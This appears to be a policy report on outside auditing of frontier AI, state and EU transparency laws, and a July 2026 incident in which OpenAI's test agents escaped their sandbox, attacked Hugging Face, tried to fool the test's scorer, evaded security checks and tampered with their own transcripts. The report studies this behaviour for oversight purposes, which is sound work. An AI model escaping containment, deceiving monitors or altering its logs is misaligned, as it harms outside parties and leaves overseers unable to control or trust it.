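A frontier model is expensive to train but easy to copy once someone has the weights. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and it soon appeared in full on a public file-sharing network.

Even limited access carries risks. A competitor can query a model many thousands of times and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. Charnock and colleagues warn that output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design. Versions without safeguards could help an evaluator, or someone who steals an evaluator's password, plan a cyberattack. Goyal and colleagues add that researchers have extracted training data through ordinary APIs. Such data can include personal information.

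Auditors may also work for several developers and unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Giving them access takes staff time too, because somebody has to set it up, answer questions and supervise the auditors, often just before a release.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to rank these dangers in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, and rated each type of access against risks such as theft, tampering and stolen passwords. Google supported the work.

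Permission to change a model's internal workings ranked as the most dangerous type of access, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a hidden trigger. Permission to read them carried a high risk of theft. Ordinary queries were among the safest types of access but still carried a medium risk of theft through distillation. Old accounts and stolen passwords made every type of access more dangerous.

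These ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Most of their examples don't involve third-party evaluation, such as the case of a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets. The LLaMA leak is closer to an evaluation leak, but Meta had sent the weights to the researchers, which structured access would avoid. The danger is real, but there is little public evidence yet of how often auditors cause leaks. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (2024) warns, however, that strict limits on access can concentrate power and stifle critical research.

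### How to let auditors in safely

Casper and colleagues describe a way to study a model's internal workings without taking a copy, which they call de facto white-box access. The auditor sends a program to the developer's servers, where it runs on the model, and gets back only the results. This would allow nearly all the tests that full access allows, although the developer would have to stop the auditor from smuggling the weights out through the results.

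For more sensitive material, auditors can work at the company's offices on its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows two practices from company mergers. A clean room is an isolated place, physical or digital, for reading confidential material. A clean team is a group of people who may read it but take no part in decisions where knowing it would create a conflict of interest. For the protein agent, one auditor could read the secret recipe on site and tell colleagues only whether the agent's reason for dropping each run made sense.

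Hurel and colleagues recommend tiered access, with more for evaluators whose clearance or task justifies it. They would also have developers and evaluators:

- vet the evaluators' staff and assess their security before granting access;
- use hardware keys as well as passwords;
- set accounts to expire automatically;
- log each session and review it;
- agree in advance how to destroy data and report leaks.

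A developer that reviews the auditor's sessions can learn the test from the queries and train its next model to pass it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore calls for secure environments that stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests. One compromise would be to store the session logs with a third party and open them only if someone suspects a leak.

Secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a computer chip, might let auditors run tests on a developer's model without either party seeing the other's secrets. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but as of January 2026 only on small systems not in commercial use. Until enclaves can handle a full-sized frontier model, auditors who need to see its internal workings will probably have to use the developer's own machines.

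## Transparency laws without audits, 2023–2025

Until 2025, developers of frontier models chose which outsiders could test their models and on what terms. California and New York both considered requiring yearly audits, but the laws they passed rely mainly on what companies publish and report about themselves.

### Voluntary access in 2023 and 2024

Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI let the Alignment Research Center (a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR) test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. OpenAI disclosed that the testers could not fine-tune the model and did not have the final version.

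In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the White House that their own staff and outsiders would test major new models before release. The promises did not specify how much time the outsiders would have or how much they could see. That November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, leading developers agreed that governments should help test new models, and Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes to do this work.

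Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had still not let the British institute test their models before release. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements, also voluntary, with the American institute. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure and limit severe risks, but nobody could enforce the promise. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a safety document for it. Google said the first release had been experimental.

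### SB 1047 and its audit clause

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, tried to make such duties compulsory. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety protocol before training and to be able to shut the model down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused mass casualties.

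From January 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. The developer would have had to keep the full audit report for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the state's attorney general on request. The public could have read a redacted version. An earlier draft of the bill, analyzed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*, would have started the audits in 2028.

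Parts of the bill would have suited an audit of research agents. The protocol had to be specific enough for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it. It also had to explain how the developer's tests addressed the danger of someone using the model to create another powerful model. The ban on unreasonable risk covered use inside the company, except for work exclusively related to training or evaluating the model itself, so it would probably have applied to a developer whose agents were building its next model.

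Supporters, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that competing companies should not be the only judges of their own safety, and that lawsuits after a catastrophe would come too late. Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. OpenAI argued that the federal government should set the rules. Other critics feared that companies would stop publishing model weights if they could be liable for how others used them. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned of harm to universities and open research.

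Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised its choice of models more than its audits. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He then asked Li and two other academics to lead a working group. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify".

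### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published its voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is for the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of these.

A company that signs the chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test each of these models, in addition to its own tests. There are two exceptions:

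- The model is similar to one that has already been through the full process, and is at least as safe.
- The company searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company itself decides, at least at first, whether either exception applies. The first exception needs careful checking because an agent could become riskier when its developer gives it new tools, even if the underlying model closely resembles the last one.

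The Code gives examples of suitable access, including activations, output probabilities and versions of the model with the fewest safeguards. It suggests that 20 working days are enough for most tests. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' queries and the model's answers without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train the next model to pass the same test. After release, the company must also offer some outside evaluators free access for research, and must not retaliate against those who test in good faith. This resembles the safe harbour Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues had proposed.

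The company writes a Model Report on each model for the Commission's AI Office. *AI Audits*, a memo comparing European and American rules, notes that this report must include any available results from outside evaluators and security reviewers, or explain why there are none. Signatories must keep documentation of the model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years, and records of serious incidents for at least five. A company could meet these requirements without keeping a decision log for its research agents.

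The Code also sets deadlines for a first report after a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident.

| Harm | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying out its own | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

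The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A research agent with access to a company's computers seems most likely to trigger the five-day category, which has no direct counterpart in the AI Act's deadlines for high-risk systems. An agent that quietly dropped 12 unwelcome results would not normally trigger any of the four categories.

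*AI Audits* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories as of 1 September 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised, though not conclusive, way to show that it meets its legal duties, which are the same whether or not it signs. Meta, which did not sign, has to convince the AI Office by other means. Under the Code, outside evaluators test the model, but no independent auditor has to check whether the company follows its own safety framework.

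### How California and New York dropped their audits

In 2025, Wiener proposed another bill, SB 53. His office described it as codifying the companies' voluntary commitments in a press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) proposed adding a yearly audit of whether each large developer followed its own safety protocol. The audits would start in 2030, to give "the nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. *AI Audits* reports that auditors would have had access to all reasonably necessary materials and the attorney general would have received a summary within 30 days.

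The audit requirement lasted less than two months. The committee's analysis of 11 September lists it first among the provisions that legislators had cut "to address opposition concerns". They had also:

- lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
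- made companies' assessments of risk from internal use confidential, when the July draft would have put them on the companies' websites.

Winshell (2025) says in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law.

Trade secrets probably mattered more than cost in the opposition to audits. The most basic audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* would cost a company at the $500 million threshold about 0.1% of its revenue. Even after the bill no longer required audits, three business groups complained in a letter that confidential summaries sent to the state could reach cybercriminals or foreign adversaries. The legislature's floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), quotes the letter. The shortage of auditors was also a problem, but the 2030 start date had been meant to solve it.

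A less obvious cut reduced what companies must tell the public about outside tests. The July draft would have required a company to disclose how much access it gave outside evaluators before release, for how long, whether they were independent, and what limits it placed on their work or on publication. The final law requires only a summary of "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". If the evaluators had less than a week, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the company would not have to say so.

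New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act lost its audit requirement before it passed. According to *AI Audits*, one draft required a yearly audit with a certificate signed by the lead auditor. The next draft, which legislators passed in June 2025, dropped the audit but still required records of safety tests detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated replacement on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, does not require such records. It also lacks the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

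Bills introduced in Illinois and Michigan in 2025 still called for yearly audits, and Illinois returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 315.

### What the two laws require

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047. Both laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer whose combined revenue with its affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has further duties.

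| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one, follow it and review it every year | The same, but it must describe the company's practices "in detail" |
| Report with each new model | Basic facts from all frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The same |
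| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery | Report within 72 hours of establishing or reasonably believing that one occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | Tell a suitable authority within 24 hours | The same |
| Risk from internal use | Large developers send a summary, normally every three months | The same |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if their job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents | No provision |
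| Maximum penalty for large developers | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The incident deadlines apply only to events that meet a narrow definition of "critical safety incident". New York exempts its accredited universities when they do academic research on AI models. California has no such exemption, but a university that rents a model is not a frontier developer in either state. The laboratory that compared protein recipes A and B would therefore have no duties under either law.

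Both laws punish a large developer that breaks its own framework, which makes its promises enforceable but may encourage companies to promise less. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic argued the opposite, that without a legal duty, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Both effects are possible, because the law keeps companies from abandoning disclosure altogether but sets no minimum standard for the tests or safeguards they describe.

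California's whistleblower rules may partly make up for the lack of an auditor. A company may not punish a covered employee who tells the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it.

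An engineer who supervises research agents and notices that they are hiding failed tests may not count as a covered employee under SB 53. The engineer could still use California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations. SB 53 would not protect an outside contractor who reads transcripts.

### What the states learn about internal research agents

Both laws address the danger a model can pose before its release. A large developer must explain in its framework how it handles catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must then send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of this risk.

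A summary can leave out a lot. Suppose a developer has 1,000 research staff and, like OpenAI in August 2026, uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In a quarter with 63 working days, its agents would do about 195,000 agent-workdays of research. The state would receive one summary that the company wrote of its own assessment. Neither law requires the company to attach transcripts, count its agents or keep a decision log.

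The summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This includes help with weapons of mass destruction, serious crimes or cyberattacks that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control. If an agent comparing two ways of training the next model drops 12 of 200 runs because the results are poor, the mistake could shape that model. The company still need not mention it unless it connects the mistake to a catastrophic risk in its assessment.

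The case is harder if the 200 runs were safety tests, because the company might then publish a false statement about its model's risks, which both laws forbid. But both excuse a statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that had checked a sample of the agent's logs would have a good defence, while one that had never looked at them would have more trouble arguing that its statement was reasonable. The attorney general would first have to learn about the dropped runs, however.

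Few people are allowed to read the summaries. In California they go to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know", and they are exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 lets the OES and the attorney general pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor, federal agencies and other state bodies, but it does not mention the summaries. The OES could argue that it may share them anyway, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise against it because the legislature named only the other two kinds of report.

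The OES must also publish a yearly report with anonymous totals, but only on critical safety incidents. The public could therefore read about incidents without learning how the companies assess the agents they use internally.

The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has more freedom to share information. It may pass the summaries to other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. In its annual report, due from 2028, the office may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, except trade secrets and other sensitive details.

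New York's confidentiality clause has what looks like a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from the state's freedom of information law, but the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A separate clause protects reports that the office shares with other agencies. A journalist could argue that summaries the office doesn't share are open to the public, though a court might well treat the wrong section number as a drafting mistake.

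Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a summary that explained how an agent had escaped its monitoring could help someone repeat the escape. But the number of agents, the share of research they do and how often people review their work are much less sensitive, and OpenAI already publishes some figures of this kind.

### The first year of SB 53

The best-informed review so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), by a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The group concludes that frontier AI risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented. Models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The group expects such incidents to become more frequent and more serious.

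It defends the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to stricter rules. But it concludes that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Those are large gaps in a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence. Their size cannot yet be judged from official figures, because the first yearly incident report is not due until January 2027.

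The writers know the law well, but some have close ties to it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a member of the writing group, co-led the working group that proposed "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic. Another member has since joined the OES.

Singer and colleagues say SB 53 lets government bodies verify what companies tell them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to do this, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law supports this objection. The OES must review the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 gives it no power to enter a company, interview staff or demand logs. The attorney general can seek evidence in an investigation or lawsuit, but needs some reason to start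 one.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless calls compulsory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a reasonable argument against writing a fixed safety test into law, but a weaker one against audits like those in the July draft of SB 53. Those audits would have checked each company against its own protocol, so they could have changed as the protocol did.

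Singer and colleagues also call on California to respond to recursive self-improvement, which they define as AI fully automating AI research and possibly setting off an "intelligence explosion". SB 53 covers internal use in general but does not mention AI that builds AI. SB 1047 came closer by requiring protocols to address the use of one model to create another.

For now, most public information about automated AI research comes from the companies. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic used previously unreported internal data to show that AI was speeding up its development of new models, but said AI could not yet design its own successor without people. A company can stop publishing such figures whenever they become embarrassing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research and report incidents.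 New York could act sooner, because the RAISE Act lets the state's new office add reporting requirements by regulation once the law takes effect in January 2027.

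## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and its outside investigation

In July 2026, about six months after California's SB 53 took effect, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents cut off from the internet and from one another.

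Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. Agents left the test environment, found one another on an improvised message board and looked for ways to pass anyway. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and 700 joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

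OpenAI's technical report gives most of these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents are misusing an internal service. The on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff discover that someone has taken administrator control of the service, and OpenAI takes it offline. Cybersecurity tests resume on 7 July |
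| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous AI agent |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were responsible and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |
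| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

The alert of 19 July did not indicate that Hugging Face was involved. The companies made that connection by comparing records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

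The public learned the details slowly. On 24 July, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

### Whether state law required a report

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a "critical safety incident" and require a report only for events in one of its four categories. Soon after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared it with these categories in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

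| Category | Did the breach qualify? |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm | No. The damage was far below the threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No. OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
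| A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear |

An event must meet all three parts of the fourth category. In July there was little public evidence on the first part, deception. Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might have used every available means to finish a task, without hiding anything from OpenAI.

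The August reports make it easier to argue that deception occurred. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. Whenever the agents wrote down their aim, it was to fool the automated scorer. Agents also frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks, including OpenAI's. Those checks are plainly controls, even though OpenAI could argue that a scorer only marks a test and is not part of its "controls or monitoring".

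Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets the second part too. OpenAI had designed the test to bring out hacking skill in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

They expect the third part, materially increased catastrophic risk, to be the hardest to show, because most improvements in a model's abilities raise the possible damage and this breach was far from mass injury. In its own report, OpenAI has since called the abilities on display "a critical shift in the security landscape" and warned that criminals may copy the method. A state attorney general could quote both statements, but OpenAI could accept them and still deny that the breach showed a greater risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The case for a compulsory report is stronger than it was in July but still uncertain, and OpenAI is the first to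 decide whether one is required.

Whether the events met California's definition of a critical safety incident matters more here than the reporting deadline. California allows 15 days from discovery, so if OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August, two weeks after it went public. It would be more awkward for the company if the events of 5 July already amounted to a critical safety incident, because the report would then have been due on 20 July. But at that point no outsider was known to have suffered harm, and catastrophic risk would have been even harder to prove.

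A list of warning signs like the one for nuclear plants would have prevented the argument. If the list had included an agent taking administrator rights that nobody gave it, OpenAI would have had to report on 5 July, six days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

### What a report would have contained

California requires an incident report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. OpenAI could have met the requirement with something like this: "11–13 July 2026. Models deceived the developer's controls. During an internal security test, agents left their environment and entered another company's systems. Internal use: yes."

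Officials would have learned less from that than from OpenAI's public statement of 21 July. Arnold and Llerena list what else officials would need to know, including how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had, whether OpenAI had seen similar behaviour before, and how long it took to notice the breach.

OpenAI's technical report answers many of these questions and discloses some embarrassing facts, including the warnings of 27 June and 5 July and that an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. But it came 36 days after the first disclosure, and OpenAI chose what to include. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report omits the prompt OpenAI gave the agents. Hugging Face had published its own account four weeks earlier,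 with lines of code and evidence from its systems.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on whether an event is likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. Unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures could all qualify even without any injury. A company would send a brief notice first if a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem. They also want agencies to have the power to investigate, since officials often can't know what to ask for until after the event.

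A duty that broad could produce a great many reports. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving, across all the major AI companies. Arnold and Llerena would address this by letting companies combine and anonymise some reports and send them periodically. That would work for incidents such as an agent cheating on a coding test, but not for the discovery of 5 July, when a prompt report might have led someone to ask why the tests were about to restart.

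### Whether EU duties reached an unreleased model

The AI Act's duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems did not apply, because the rules on those systems had not yet taken effect and a hacking test is not a high-risk use. The separate duties on the most capable general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Counted from 20 July, that deadline would have expired on 25 July.

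The research model probably fell outside these duties. OpenAI had not put it on the market, and only a small number of its staff used it, for internal research. Pistillo's argument that the Act can cover internal models depends on a company using them in the EU, and neither August report places this model there. The Act's exemption for testing before release excludes tests in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as tests that people run outside the laboratory to gather data. These agents reached the real world by escaping a closed test, which does not fit that definition.

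If OpenAI was already offering GPT-5.6 Sol in the EU in July, the reporting duty could have covered the model's part in the attack, even though the agents ran on a version with fewer safeguards. One Sol agent ran its own code on a Hugging Face server, and others read or copied private data. The Commission could therefore have been entitled to a report on Sol, which ran 5% of the agents, but not on the model that ran the other 95%. The Commission had no power to enforce these duties until 2 August.

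### The terms of the outside inquiry

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let outsiders investigate. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000 at usual API prices.

The agreement limited them to seven questions:

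- Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company or only under test?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal their actions?
- Did they collaborate?
- Did the nature of the test contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's infrastructure and how the behaviour arose in training.

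In late July, METR had called for more than the agreement provided. It wanted AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. According to The Decoder, the central questions would be what "motives" lay behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. The agreement covered the agents' stated reasoning but not the origins of that reasoning.

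The investigators had unusually rich evidence. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' full written reasoning, and a copy of the message board, which contained over 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset.

The investigators also could not query the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers had no access either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning decisions to test the agents' stated reasons. A company could keep a sealed copy for such tests, to be run under supervision.

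### How the investigators checked their evidence

OpenAI selected about 80 transcripts for the first visit, which was meant to be the only one. It added about 200 more when the investigators asked for a broader set, but the investigators still didn't know how much was missing.

On their second visit, the investigators measured how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with around 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them a much larger set of transcripts. This time they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that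 produced them, and they estimate that the agents in the set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

Other auditors could use this method, because it needs only two records of the same events and a random sample from one of them. The investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had succeeded in tampering with transcripts, so the original two-day visit alone would have missed it.

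Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so log entries need to be both produced and kept on systems that the agent cannot reach. Every alteration they found was a small, obvious test, though they can't rule out subtler ones. A hash chain would not have helped, because these entries were false from the start. Agents also often edited or deleted log files within their reach, but this did not affect the transcripts because OpenAI recorded them separately.

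The two August reports are hard to reconcile on whether tampering affected the logs. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the scope of their investigation.

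### Using a suspect as an investigator

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). Even at one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and 65,000 hours to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack.

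These agents made mistakes that took time to notice, and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that one researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation". One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the tampering entirely. Sol also tended to adopt the outlook of the agent it was reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

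Wijk and colleagues did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. They say the inquiry would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents under investigation, but using one through its maker's API would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that problem, but it would have to be good enough for the work.

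### Criticism of the terms, and METR's reply

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, except a general account of the inquiry's scope and terms. It limited the published version to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from over 100 in the private version. It also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They state that, except where noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

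In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, readers called the team too small and the questions too narrow. One asked why nobody outside OpenAI was investigating the agents' intrusion into its own infrastructure. Another argued that the report could not count as independent, because OpenAI could edit it and refuse METR access next time. This reader praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms. Others defended the arrangement, pointing out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice and that the result was much better than a company report alone.

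Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it does not want to discourage them from sharing information about incidents. The investigators knew that a harsh report might lead developers to keep outsiders away in future. They acknowledge that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

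That is an unusually frank admission, and it describes the same pressure that Arthur Andersen faced from Enron, except that METR stood to lose access rather than fees. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest but not this one. The published findings are somewhat reassuring because they include the tampering and the inquiry's own weaknesses. But outsiders can't judge whether a team with no access to lose would have pressed harder on the questions that OpenAI excluded.

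One of the LessWrong critics named the NTSB as the model to follow. Unlike the outside investigation of the breach, an NTSB investigation does not depend on the company's goodwill.

| | Inquiry at OpenAI | NTSB investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | OpenAI agreed to it | The law gives the board the task |
| Scope | OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions | The board decides what bears on the cause |
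| Evidence | OpenAI chose whether to grant each request | Companies that take part may not withhold relevant information |
| Central exhibit | No access to the main model | The board takes the flight recorders to its own laboratory |
| Report | OpenAI commented on drafts and could redact them | The board writes its analysis without the companies, which may file their own findings |
| Purpose | Describe the agents' behaviour | Find the probable cause and recommend changes |

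The voluntary inquiry began nine days after OpenAI realised what had happened and produced a public report within a month, whereas the NTSB often takes a year or more. But a board like the NTSB could have asked why the tests restarted on 7 July, and OpenAI could not have declared that question out of scope.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has expressed some support for compulsory checks, which several American bills of 2026 also propose. According to a reporter's notes in thezvi's newsletter *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman said in Congress that federal independent auditing "makes a lot of sense". He was also open to compulsory testing before release, but said the "right version matters a lot".

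### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped running ExploitGym and, by 25 July, had halted all work with the research model and others derived from it. It has since isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their internet access. It is also writing a procedure to define who may stop an experiment and which kinds of behaviour staff must report to more senior people.

OpenAI's largest change is to its monitoring. Before the breach, it had mainly used software to check the written reasoning of agents that helped its staff write code. It has since extended these checks to training and evaluation, and aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

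That last rule may matter more than the software. On 27 June the alert worked, and staff traced the activity to the right test but decided to let it run. Under the new rule, they would have needed a reason to continue.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. The next group of agents may do something its monitoring does not yet detect. OpenAI's plan also does not commit the company to letting outsiders investigate the next incident. METR separately examined OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported in October 2026 that it had significant gaps as of 21 July.

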